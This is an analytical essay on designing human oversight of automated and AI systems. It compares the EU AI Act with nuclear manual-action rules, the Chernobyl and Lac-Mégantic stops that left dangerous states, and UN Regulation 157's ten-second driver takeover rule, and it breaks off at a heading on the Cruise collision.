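The NRC has asked for more proof when companies want to use people in place of physical fire protection. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of both main and backup safety equipment. The NRC then required plants to separate such cables with fire barriers, or with distance and sprinklers. In the 1990s a widely used barrier material turned out not to last as long as it should. Some plants never replaced it and instead planned to send staff to operate valves and circuit breakers by hand during a fire.

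The NRC told the industry in 2002 that plants could not replace physical protection with manual actions by operators without approval. It then drafted a rule to allow manual actions that met certain criteria. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, objected to letting manual actions replace physical protection. Most of the more than 400 public comments on an earlier draft of the criteria had raised the same objection. The NRC abandoned the rule because it would not much reduce the number of exemption requests, rather than because of these objections. It kept the criteria as guidance for the staff who review those requests.

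The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) covers only actions outside the main control room after a fire, but its method could apply much more widely. An action is *feasible* if people can complete it in the time available, and *reliable* if different crews can do so dependably under varying conditions. If a crew succeeds once in three attempts, the action is feasible but has not been shown to be reliable.

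To show that the action is feasible, a company times a randomly chosen working crew carrying it out. The demonstration should start with the alarms and instrument readings that a real fire would produce, so that the measured time includes working out what is happening. By contrast, Boeing's simulator test of the 737 MAX's trim system left out the false warnings that pilots would face. The NRC also wants the demonstration to use the smallest crew that might be on duty, wearing breathing apparatus if they would need it. No one assigned to the action can also be fighting the fire.

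No company can safely reproduce every condition of a fire when it tests a crew. To show that its crews can respond reliably, it therefore has to allow extra time for problems such as smoke, a stiff valve, a locked door or a slower crew.

### A worked example

The NRC worked through several cases with six experts in 2004. In one, a fire could make a reactor's relief valves open, causing the kind of leak that damaged Three Mile Island. An operator prevents this by going to an electrical cabinet and pulling the valves' fuses. The figures in this case were assumed for illustration, but the experts, including a former operator, considered the times for the action itself reasonable for many plants.

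| Component | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detect the fire and find its location | 5 |
| Give the operator the procedure and instructions | 1 |
| Walk to the cabinet | 1 |
| Find and pull the fuses | 1 |
| Report back to the control room | 1 |
| **Time required in the demonstration** | **9** |
| Extra time for conditions the demonstration could not reproduce | 9 |
| **Time required with the margin** | **18** |
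| **Time available** | **20** |

The action is feasible because nine minutes is less than 20. It also counts as reliable because 18 minutes is less than 20. The plant could therefore take credit for the action if it met the other criteria, such as staffing and training.

Now suppose the operator has to put on breathing apparatus, which adds two minutes (an invented figure). The demonstration then takes 11 minutes, so the action is still feasible. Doubling that gives 22 minutes, which is too long for the plant to rely on the action. The company could store the apparatus closer to the cabinet or assign a second person. If neither saved enough time, it would have to protect the cables physically.

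Under the British rule, even the original version would normally fail. An analyst would allow 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis and four for the action, a total of 34 minutes, which is well over 20. ONR's rule is mainly for designing new plants and the NRC's guidance is for deciding on exceptions at old ones, but the same plant, with the same operator and fuses, could pass one test and fail the other.

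The extra nine minutes is the weakest figure in the table. The experts' first estimates of how much time to add ranged from one minute to 30. After they discussed their reasons, five of the six settled on nine to 12 minutes and the other on 18. They found no data they could use directly, and they considered the then-current edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard too broad and lacking a clear technical basis. They eventually recommended at least doubling the demonstrated time. The NRC included their work as an illustration and does not require the doubling.

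Doubling a demonstrated time may not be enough for very fast responses. If Boeing had tested only the quicker of its two simulator pilots and doubled the result, it would have allowed eight seconds, but the slower pilot needed more than ten. Estimates made without any demonstration can be even less accurate. The experts heard that complex manual actions one plant expected to take 30 minutes took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic trial.

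A provider could draw up the same table for each failure that it expects an overseer to handle. It could fill in most of the rows without understanding how the AI system works inside. At a waterworks, engineers could calculate how quickly chlorine would reach a dangerous level with the dosing pump at full power, regardless of why the AI controller set it there. The calculation is much harder for an AI agent that sends instructions to many other systems, because no physical equipment limits how much harm it can do in a minute.

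### Licences, simulators and procedures

When the NRC closed the time issue, it relied on operator training that is specified in far more detail than the AI Act's "necessary" competence. Under the American licensing rule, eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987), operators and the senior operators who direct them must pass an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. To keep a licence active, an operator must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter.

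Article 26 has no practice requirement of this kind. But operators spend most of their control-room hours monitoring, which Bainbridge thought did little to preserve skill. They have to get their emergency practice in simulators, and a simulator that matches their own plant lets them learn how that plant's instruments would behave in an emergency.

Operators also have better procedures than in 1979. Older emergency procedures were based on events, so an operator had to identify the accident before choosing the right instructions. "Symptom-based" procedures start from what the instruments show. If pressure and temperature indicate that the reactor's water is close to boiling, the operators keep adding water, whether the cause is a stuck valve, a broken pipe or something nobody has identified. Enbridge's rule on oil shortfalls worked similarly, but the staff didn't follow it because they thought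 they knew the cause.

Symptom-based procedures may be even more valuable for AI systems. An overseer often cannot tell why a trained model produced a strange output, but can measure the chlorine, pressure or flow. A deployer could base the instructions on those measurements.

The NRC also tests whether the people, procedures and equipment work together. Its guide for reviewing control rooms, NUREG-0711, calls for "performance-based tests" in which plant staff handle realistic events on a simulator. Reviewers should check that staff finish their tasks in time, understand what the plant is doing and have a manageable workload, according to the NRC's quotation of the guide. Reviewers should also look at the smallest permitted crew and at shift changes, when Enbridge's staff lost important information.

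Langer and colleagues proposed a similar experiment for AI oversight. Nuclear plants show that an industry can run such tests routinely, although the nuclear industry has few control rooms and large budgets. The NRC's fire guidance also offers a way to limit the testing. It calls for repeated demonstrations of complex actions but lets regular training cover simple ones that leave plenty of spare time.

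### Costs and limits

Even so, the paperwork is considerable. The ninth revision of one plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment and sketches of each fire area. It covers only what staff might have to do outside the control room after a single fire. A small water utility could not produce such an evaluation for every possible error by an AI controller, so the provider would have to do much of the work and the utility would have to check that the results held for its own staff.

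Extra time also does not correct operators' wrong beliefs about what is happening. At Three Mile Island the operators had about two hours before the water fell below the top of the core, and at Enbridge the staff had ten hours before the first restart. Either crew would have met a 30-minute limit easily if it had known what was wrong. ONR accepts that time is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the main one. The alarms, procedures and training have to make the right diagnosis likely within the time allowed.

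The 30-minute rule also depends on automatic protection that engineers can trust without supervision. Nuclear safety systems mostly respond to a few measurements in ways that engineers can analyse in advance. A model trained on data is poorly suited to that job if nobody can predict how it will behave in a rare emergency. A waterworks that wanted to give its overseer 30 minutes to respond would do better to put a simple, independent limit on the dosing pump than to trust the AI controller for that long.

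### New reactors that need no operator action

The NRC has recently taken the idea of doing without operators further. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported in March that the regulator had finished new licensing rules for advanced reactors more than a year before its legal deadline. Part 53 is optional for companies and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

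Part 53 divides plants by whether their safety depends on people. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that the designers of a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" have shown that it meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to deal with an accident. All other plants are "interaction-dependent" and, under eCFR's *Operator licensing*, still need individually licensed operators and senior operators.

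At a self-reliant plant, "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones. The plant trains and examines them and maintains their proficiency, and anyone who does not comply with these programmes may not work the controls (CustomsMobile copy of the rule). The design must let operators receive reactor data, promptly send out operations and maintenance staff, and immediately carry out their part of the emergency plan (eCFR). This list does not include stopping the reactor, although the licence allows operators to work the controls that change its power.

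The rule on "load following", in which a plant varies its output with demand, requires something that can immediately refuse a demand if meeting it could endanger the plant. Under the text in the eCFR, this can be a licensed operator, but it can also be an automated control system or an automatic protection system with extra-cautious limits.

No plant yet has an operating record under Part 53, so nobody knows how well these operators would cope with an accident that the designers had not foreseen. They would have even less reason than today's operators to practise stepping in, which is the problem Bainbridge described. But before the company can use the lighter licensing, it has to prove that the plant stays safe if nobody acts. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement to show that a process would stay safe if the overseer did nothing.

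## Stops that left a dangerous state: Chernobyl and Lac-Mégantic

Article 14 of the AI Act requires an overseer's stop button to bring a system to a halt "in a safe state". At the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986, and on a railway line above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in 2013, people stopped a machine with the control meant for that purpose, and the control worked, at least mechanically. The reactor's rods started to move, but nine seconds later the reactor was breaking apart. The locomotive's engine stopped, but after an hour the train, loaded with crude oil, started rolling towards the town.

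### Why Chernobyl's rods first added power

A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms, releasing more neutrons. "Reactivity" measures whether the reaction is growing or shrinking. Operators lower reactivity by pushing control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core, and raise it by pulling them out. At Chernobyl, the emergency button sent rods down into the core from above.

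According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revision of the first report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, nearly every rod also had a length of graphite, called a displacer, below the absorber. The displacer kept water out of the space the absorber left when an operator raised the rod. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the displacer increased the rod's effect on the reaction.

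But the displacer was shorter than the core, which was seven metres high. When a rod was all the way up, its displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. As the rod moved down, its absorber entered the top of the core and reduced the reactivity there, while the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom and raised the reactivity there. The rods moved at about 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite took roughly three seconds to push out the water. The overall effect on the reactor depended on how many rods started from the top and where in the core most of the power came from.

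The core's size made the problem worse. Just before the accident, the chain reactions in its upper and lower halves were running almost independently, so the absorbers entering the top did little to restrain the reaction at the bottom.

### How the emergency button became unsafe

Chernobyl's operators had to maintain an "operating reactivity margin", roughly the amount of neutron absorption still in the core, measured in control rods. In a 1991 report that the IAEA reprinted as an annex, a Soviet commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg cited later calculations of what an emergency shutdown would do at different margins. The unit β in the table is the fraction of neutrons that appear with a delay. If reactivity rises more than one β above the level for steady power, the power can multiply within a fraction of a second.

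| Margin at the start | Calculated effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strongly reduces reactivity |
| About 15 rods | Reduces reactivity by less than one β in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Increases reactivity for the first eight seconds |

The same button could therefore slow the chain reaction or speed it up, depending on how the crew had run the reactor in the hours before.

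On 25 April 1986 the staff were preparing to test whether a turbine could keep powering the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had reduced the reactor to about half power when the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test, and they held it there until late that evening. At 12:28 a.m., as they switched between automatic controllers, the power fell from about 500 megawatts of heat to about 30, for reasons the commission could not fully explain.

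Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel after a drop in power, so the operators had to pull out more rods to raise the power again. They reached only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, and went ahead anyway. The cooling water was entering the core just 3°C below boiling. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so any extra boiling would increase the power.

The commission judged that from about 12:30 a.m. nobody could have used the emergency system without damaging the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. If it was right, the crew ran the reactor for more than 50 minutes without a usable emergency stop, and no instrument warned them. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. A calculation after the accident put the margin at eight rods shortly before the test.

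The operators had broken the operating rules, which set a minimum of 15 rods. But they thought the minimum was there to keep the power even across the core, and their procedures did not explain that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The commission also described how a crew could have reached a similar state without making a mistake. An automatic reduction from full power, starting from a permitted margin of 26 rods, could have left fewer than 15 about an hour later. Shutting down the reactor at that point could have caused the same accident.

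### Nine seconds

The test began at 1:23:04 a.m., and an operator pressed the emergency button 36 seconds later. The commission could not establish why, since it found no reading that warranted a shutdown. Times in the table start from the button press.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rods start to move down. |
| 3 | Alarms indicate that the power is too high and rising too fast. It has passed 530 megawatts. |
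| 6 to 6.5 | The four pumps running on the slowing turbine disconnect. |
| 7 | Flow from the other four pumps drops by 40%, and steam pressure rises sharply. |
| 9 | A signal indicates high pressure around the core, a sign that a fuel channel has burst. The rod drives lose power. |
| About 20 | The operating log records "severe shocks" and rods that stopped before reaching the bottom. |

Calculations suggest that nearly all the power shifted to the bottom two metres of the core and that total power rose tens of times over in about five seconds. Fuel burst and came into contact with the water, which made more steam and raised the reactivity again. The commission thought three or four broken fuel assemblies would have been enough to wreck the reactor and jam the rods. The rods needed 18 seconds to travel fully and were about halfway down. Two workers died that night and another 28 people died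 of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

An automatic stop might have done no better. Before the test, the crew had followed their procedures for such low power and disabled a system that would have shut down the reactor when the second turbine stopped. The IAEA's advisers wrote in 1986 that this system would have saved the reactor. They withdrew that view in 1992, because it would have inserted the same rods into the same core and might well have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds earlier.

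### What the designers knew

Engineers had measured the effect in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4. The reactor's chief design engineer told the other plants about it, promised a new rod design, and recommended that operators fully raise no more than 150 of the 211 rods. The plants never adopted the limit, and the new rods did not arrive before the accident. According to the IAEA, people in the industry apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The limit might not have been enough, because it would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

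Soviet rules were much more specific about shutdown than Article 14 is about a safe state. At least one system had to be able to stop the chain reaction and keep it stopped under any normal or accident conditions, even if one of its most effective parts failed. Pressing the emergency button had to end the reaction quickly and reliably. The designers had to show in their documents that the emergency rods could do this without excessive damage to the fuel.

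The commission found that the reactor met none of these requirements. The rules also required the designers to list every violation in the plant's safety report, but they listed none, and the authorities approved the report. A precise definition of a safe state is therefore of little use unless someone independent tests the design against it.

After the accident, engineers replaced the rods with a design that left no column of water at the bottom and cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. They added 24 fast rods that reduce reactivity by more than two β in under 2.5 seconds. They also installed a numerical display of the margin in the control room and set a minimum power of 700 megawatts for steady operation.

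### How much the button contributed

In 1986 Soviet officials blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators. Six years later the IAEA put more weight on the reactor's design and called the insertion of the control rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". It said the slowing pumps had probably added some reactivity too, and it did not claim to know what started the surge.

The Soviet commission went further and held that pressing the button started the accident. The records show no rise in power during the 36 seconds before operators pressed it. A study by the Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the reactor, compared 13 explanations with the recorded data and found that only the one based on the displacers was consistent with the data. The institute that designed the reactor disagreed. In its calculations, power also shifted to the bottom of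 the core, but not by enough to break the fuel, so it looked for an additional cause, such as failing pumps.

Dyatlov (1995), the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejected another part of the IAEA's account in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, an article for the trade magazine NEI. He denied that the heavy flow of coolant had brought the water close to boiling and made the reactor unstable. Dyatlov had an interest in the matter because the first official account had blamed the plant's staff, but the institute that designed the reactor also had an interest.

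The commission's explanation of what triggered the accident is more convincing, because it fits the records and needs no extra failure. Nobody can calculate with much confidence exactly how much the button contributed. In one model, changing the assumed starting power in the core by 20% changed the number of fuel assemblies that reached the bursting point from five to 40. But even the designers' calculations showed the rods raising the power at the bottom of the core, so the button could not reliably bring the reactor to a safe state, whatever else went wrong that night.

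### The engine that held the train

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway train with 72 tank cars of crude oil stopped for the night at Nantes, Quebec, on a slope 7.2 miles from Lac-Mégantic. The train had three braking systems, which the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes in detail:

- **Hand brakes** work mechanically, one vehicle at a time, and need no air.
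- **Independent brakes** act only on the locomotives. They need air pressure, which leaks away unless an engine is running a compressor.
- **Automatic brakes** act on every vehicle. They come on when the pressure in a pipe along the train falls fast enough.

Perez notes that since 1893 American law has required brakes that act along the whole train, so that the engineer "can control its speed". But under the railway's own instructions, crews could not rely on air brakes to hold a parked train on a hill overnight.

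The engineer, working alone, set seven hand brakes and left the lead locomotive running. To test whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train, the engineer should have released all the air brakes. The engineer released the automatic brakes but not the independent ones. The train stayed still, and the engineer left for a hotel.

Soon afterwards the lead locomotive, whose engine had been badly repaired, caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. This was close to what machine builders call a category 0 stop, which simply removes the power. The shutdown put out the fire but also stopped the compressor.

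The railway sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives. The traffic controller knew no engine was running but assumed the engineer had set enough hand brakes. Nobody started another locomotive, and everyone went home. The board later calculated the forces in pounds.

| | Hand brakes | Independent brakes | Total | Needed to hold the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine running | 48,600 | 215,500 | 264,100 | 146,700 |
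| One hour after the shutdown | 48,600 | 97,400 | 146,000 | 146,700 |

The train began to move at 12:58 a.m. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15. The oil caught fire, killing 47 people and destroying 40 buildings.

Several automatic safeguards could have held the train. The automatic brakes would have come on if the air pressure had fallen by about three pounds per square inch a minute, but it fell by only about one. Switching off the breakers would normally have applied the brakes too, but a previous owner had wired the device responsible directly to the battery. Two other locomotives could restart themselves when their air ran low, but the engineer had shut them down by hand, which prevented this.

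The locomotives separated from the tank cars and came to rest in two groups on an uphill stretch beyond the town centre. About an hour and a half later, the hand brakes lost some of their grip as the wheels and brake shoes cooled. The front group rolled back towards the burning town and hit the other group at about eight miles an hour. Railway managers tightened the hand brakes at about 3:30 a.m.

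### Securement rules before and after

Canada's Rule 112 on "securement", the railway term for keeping parked trains still, required a "sufficient" number of hand brakes and a test that they held the train without help. Leaving the number open was sensible because it depends on the slope and load. The railway's chart gave nine as the minimum for a train of this length, but the board's tests showed that nine would not have held it. Without the automatic brakes, the engineer would have needed 18 to 26 hand brakes, depending on how hard they were to turn and how tightly the engineer set them.

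In the board's trials, shutting down four locomotives and setting seven hand brakes took 9 minutes 20 seconds, and setting 18 took only eight minutes longer. But other engineers on the line also tested the hand brakes with the independent brakes on, and nobody had seen this method fail because a running locomotive had always kept the train in place. Managers usually counted the hand brakes and seldom checked the test itself. Langer and colleagues' warning about checklists fits this case well.

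Twelve days after the accident, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada advised the federal transport department, Transport Canada, to review railways' procedures so that crews would not leave trains with dangerous goods unattended on main lines. The board also warned that the hand-brake test did not always work. In its final report, it recommended a physical backup for parked trains that carry such goods. Thomas's *TSB cites lax Transport Canada oversight in Lac-Mégantic disaster* lists possible backups, including a chock, more advanced brakes or a derail, which forces a runaway train off the track. Canadian rules did not yet require any of these. In October 2014, Transport Canada ordered railways to set standard minimum numbers of hand brakes on unattended trains and to add a physical means of securing them.

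A backup of this kind can be as simple as a portable chock, which can weigh as little as 20 pounds. At Nantes, the oil train was parked on the main line, which had no derail. The siding beside it had one, to keep cars from rolling out onto the main line.

### Where the two stops differed

The stop at Chernobyl was unsafe because of the state the crew had put the reactor in. The same button would probably have shut the reactor down if the core had held 30 rods' worth of absorption. At Lac-Mégantic, the stop was unsafe because it shut down an engine that seemed to be idling but was supplying most of the braking force that held the train still.

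If a stop is safe only from some starting points, the designer can redesign it, keep the process within those points, or at least warn the operator when the process leaves them. When a stop removes something the process still needs, the designer has to supply that function separately and test it with the main system off. The switches on Ethiopian 302 had both problems, because the aircraft was already badly out of trim and the switches cut off the motor that could have corrected it.

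The time available also differed. Nobody at Chernobyl could have reversed the shutdown within nine seconds, so a warning had to come before anyone pressed the button. At Nantes, anyone who knew what the engine was doing had almost an hour to start another locomotive or set more hand brakes, so a warning that the brakes were losing air would have been useful.

### What a testable safe state would specify

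The words "come to a halt in a safe state" describe only the end of a stop, but Chernobyl's reactor was destroyed on the way there. The parked train did reach a safe state, which lasted an hour. To make the phrase testable, a designer would have to specify four things:

1. **The starting conditions covered.** These are the ranges of measurements, such as levels, pressures and speeds, from which the stop is safe.
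2. **The functions that keep running.** The list should include power, air, cooling and alarms, and the stop should still be safe if one of them fails. One of the seven hand brakes at Nantes had a faulty valve and held nothing once the air was gone.
3. **How long the state holds.** The period should come from the worst plausible case. A train similar to the one at Nantes took 1 hour 35 minutes to lose the same amount of brake pressure.
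4. **Who maintains it.** Someone has to know that the state is temporary, and be able to arrive and act before it ends.

Suppose an AI controller runs the pumps that fill a town's water tank, and its stop function switches the pumps off. The town uses 100 cubic metres an hour, and the last 100 cubic metres in the tank are a reserve for fires. A duty operator needs up to an hour and a half to reach the station and start the pumps by hand. The lowest level from which the stop is safe is therefore

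100 + (1.5 × 100) = 250 cubic metres

If the tank holds 600 cubic metres when the overseer presses stop, the town has five hours before it starts to use the reserve. If the controller has let the tank fall to 200 cubic metres to save electricity, the town has one hour, and the operator may arrive too late, even though the button and the software are the same. Doubling the time allowed for the operator, as the American nuclear experts advised for manual actions after a fire, would raise the minimum to 400 cubic metres.

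The provider could then replace "safe state" with a claim that an inspector can check. The claim would be that if the tank holds more than 400 cubic metres, the low-level alarm works and demand is no higher than 100 cubic metres an hour, the town keeps its supply and its fire reserve for at least three hours after a stop, and the duty operator restarts the pumps within that time. The inspector could press the button with the tank at 400 cubic metres, watch the level and time the operator. As with the hand-brake test, the AI system would have to be fully off, because otherwise its help might affect the result.

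The provider and the deployer would have to share this work, because the provider knows what the stop switches off, while the utility knows its tank, its demand and how far away the duty operator lives. A self-learning controller might also run the plant in ways that nobody had listed among the starting conditions. The utility could therefore fit a conventional level switch that starts the pumps at 400 cubic metres, regardless of the controller's output.

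An AI agent would be harder to specify this way, because the people who have to deal with its unfinished work may not know it has stopped.

The person who stops a system may also not be its overseer. The firefighters at Nantes had a good reason to shut down the engine, but they could not be expected to know that it was holding the train. At a waterworks, an electrician or a security team might switch off the server that runs the AI controller. Information about what has to keep running, and for how long, therefore needs to be at the switch as well as in the overseer's training.

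## The ten-second takeover rule in automated driving

The AI Act gives no time limit for a takeover, but under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), a car that has been driving itself must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. If the driver does nothing, the car must bring itself to a stop. The regulation therefore specifies how long a person gets and what the machine does if nobody acts, both of which Article 14 leaves open.

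The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. It covers "automated lane keeping systems", which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver. Drivers may activate these systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a car that uses the system above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

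### From request to standstill

While the system is active, it does all the driving, and the driver may watch something on the car's own screen where national law allows. When the system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", the regulation's term for an automatic stop.

| Time since the request | What the car does |
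|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual warning along with a sound or vibration, turns off entertainment on its screen and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger and adds a physical cue, such as vibration |
| 10 seconds or later | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights on |
| During the manoeuvre | Aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and still lets the driver take over |
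| At standstill | Switches the system off, and does not move again until a person drives it |

The car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over before it starts to stop, though it may skip the wait after a severe failure. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. The regulation sets no general maximum for the wait.

For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, there is a stricter condition. The request must come early enough for the car to reach a standstill before the event, even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, or about 36.1 metres per second, a car that waits ten seconds and then brakes at the target limit travels

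(36.1 × 10) + 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 524 metres

This sequence takes about 19 seconds. At 60 km/h, it takes about 14 seconds and covers about 201 metres. Gentler braking would increase both the time and the distance, so the takeover request would have to come earlier.

The system must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects an event that couldn't be known in advance, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. That may leave less than ten seconds before the car reaches the problem, but the system must keep driving in the meantime and be able to stop for a blocked lane.

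If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves by itself. If the driver tries to switch the system off, the car may wait until the danger has passed, and it may weaken or block a steering movement that would cause a crash. The driver therefore has a narrower right to override than Article 14(4)(d) appears to give an overseer. This limit is easier to justify in a car, where a sudden pull on the wheel can kill someone within a second.

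### Monitoring the driver

The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the system requests a takeover. It gives a warning if it has detected fewer than two signs of an available driver in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, it requests a takeover.

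If a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h and the manufacturer has used the longest intervals allowed, the system could take 30 seconds to detect that the driver is asleep, 15 to warn them, 10 to wait for a response and 9 to stop the car. The car would drive for about a minute with nobody able to take over. That is tolerable only because the system can still handle the road by itself during that time.

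When a driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that they are attentive before handing over control, for instance by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. A driver can also take over by steering, but how hard and how long they must steer has to depend partly on signs of attention. These checks guard against a driver gaining control by grabbing the wheel before looking up.

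The AI Act has no comparable check on an overseer. A utility can assign a trained person to oversee an AI controller without knowing whether that person is at the desk at three in the morning. But the car checks only whether the driver is present and looking, not whether they can drive well. The driving licence is the evidence of skill, and a driver who uses the system every day may get less practice than was expected when the licence was issued.

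### How long drivers take

Researchers have timed takeovers in more than a hundred experiments, mostly in simulators. They measure when drivers look at the road, when they touch the wheel and, most often, when they resume control after a request or a critical event. The average takeover time is typically about three seconds, but averages range from less than one second to almost 20 across test conditions.

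Much of the variation in takeover times comes from how researchers set up the test. Drivers respond faster when an obstacle is close and more slowly when they are holding a phone. An experiment that gives people six seconds before a crash will therefore tend to find that they take over in less than six seconds. This shows how quickly people can take over when they have to, but not how well they understand the traffic at that point.

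Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes how they tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, with and without a distracting task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about four and a half seconds without the task and about six with it, so most drivers resumed control well within ten seconds, but a few took much longer.

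The longest time, 25.7 seconds, shows how long a system may have to wait when neither its request nor anything outside the car seems urgent. It doesn't prove that the driver needed that long, since someone with no deadline might sensibly finish a sentence and check the mirrors before taking the wheel. In a car following the fastest sequence calculated above, that driver would have taken over almost seven seconds after the car had stopped on the motorway.

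Simulator experiments may also make drivers look better prepared than they will be on the road. Participants know that researchers are studying them and usually expect a takeover request within minutes. The regulation has to work for a driver who hasn't had a request for weeks and is closer to an overseer at a reliable plant.

### Why an average is the wrong limit

Suppose nine drivers each need four seconds to take over and a tenth needs 24. The average is six seconds, so a limit set there would give nine of them enough time but the tenth far too little. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton's team advised designers to look at the range of times, not only the average.

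A better basis is the time within which, say, 99% of drivers respond in the least favourable conditions the system allows. Even then, somebody has to decide what happens when a driver responds too late. If a fleet of cars makes 10,000 takeover requests a day and drivers respond too late to 1% of them, there are 100 late responses daily.

Small experiments can't establish the takeover time that only one driver in a hundred would exceed. Even if the 26 drivers were a random sample of all drivers, roughly one driver in ten could still be slower than the slowest of them, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample also included no one over 52.

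Regulation 157 can work despite this uncertainty because a driver who takes longer than ten seconds gets a stopped car instead of a crash, provided that the fallback works. That fallback is the important part of the rule. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds was much more dangerous, because the 737 MAX had nothing to bring the aircraft to safety if they took ten.

### Hands on the wheel before the driver is ready

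The fallback protects drivers who respond too slowly, but it does less for those who take over quickly, before they understand the traffic. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, examines when drivers regain full physical and mental control. Among heavily distracted drivers, 90% had looked at the road within three to four seconds and had switched the automation off within seven to eight. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and the speedometer, which they would need to do before changing lanes.

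Steering takes even longer to settle. In a simulator experiment at the University of Leeds, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. This is closer to the time drivers need before they can reasonably attempt a difficult manoeuvre than to the time required to avoid every crash, since they could keep the car on the road sooner.

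A driver who looks ahead and takes the wheel after three seconds meets the regulation's test of attention, but may not know that a lorry is coming up from behind. Kuehn and colleagues' results suggest that a car should keep assisting the driver for some time after the handover. The regulation partly provides for this by requiring automatic emergency braking to stay on. It also allows, but doesn't require, the manufacturer to reduce steering assistance gradually so that the driver gets used to steering again.

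Acknowledging an alarm or pressing a button is the overseer's equivalent of a driver reaching the wheel. If a plant measures only how quickly its staff do this, it will underestimate how long they need to understand the process.

### The 2026 regulation

Regulators have kept the ten-second rule for lane keeping while writing broader rules for other kinds of automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a tracker of vehicle regulations, summarizes amendments adopted up to 2025 on matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference, and its summaries include no change to the ten seconds. Regulators are due to vote in March 2027 on more amendments, which cover how national authorities consult one another and how manufacturers manage safety (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026)).

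In June 2026 a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of one of them, Regulation 185, on 30 July, and it will become binding after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the working group behind the regulation expects it to take effect in January 2027.

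A companion regulation contains the same technical rules for countries that are not parties to that treaty, such as the United States. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers must instead make a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is free of unreasonable risk. They must then monitor vehicles in use and report safety problems.

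This approach can account for differences between vehicles and drivers. A lorry and a small car need different distances to stop, and a manufacturer could justify a longer wait for a driver who may be reading. But an inspector can check a ten-second wait with a stopwatch, whereas judging a safety case takes expertise. A manufacturer could also choose the experiments that make drivers' reactions seem fast. It is probably best to require both a fixed minimum wait and a safety case showing that the minimum is enough for the vehicle.

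The new rules also distinguish between systems that need a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, and systems that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a system with a fallback user must verify that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", a stable stopped state. Systems without a fallback user rely on this automatic response alone.

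### The Cruise collision

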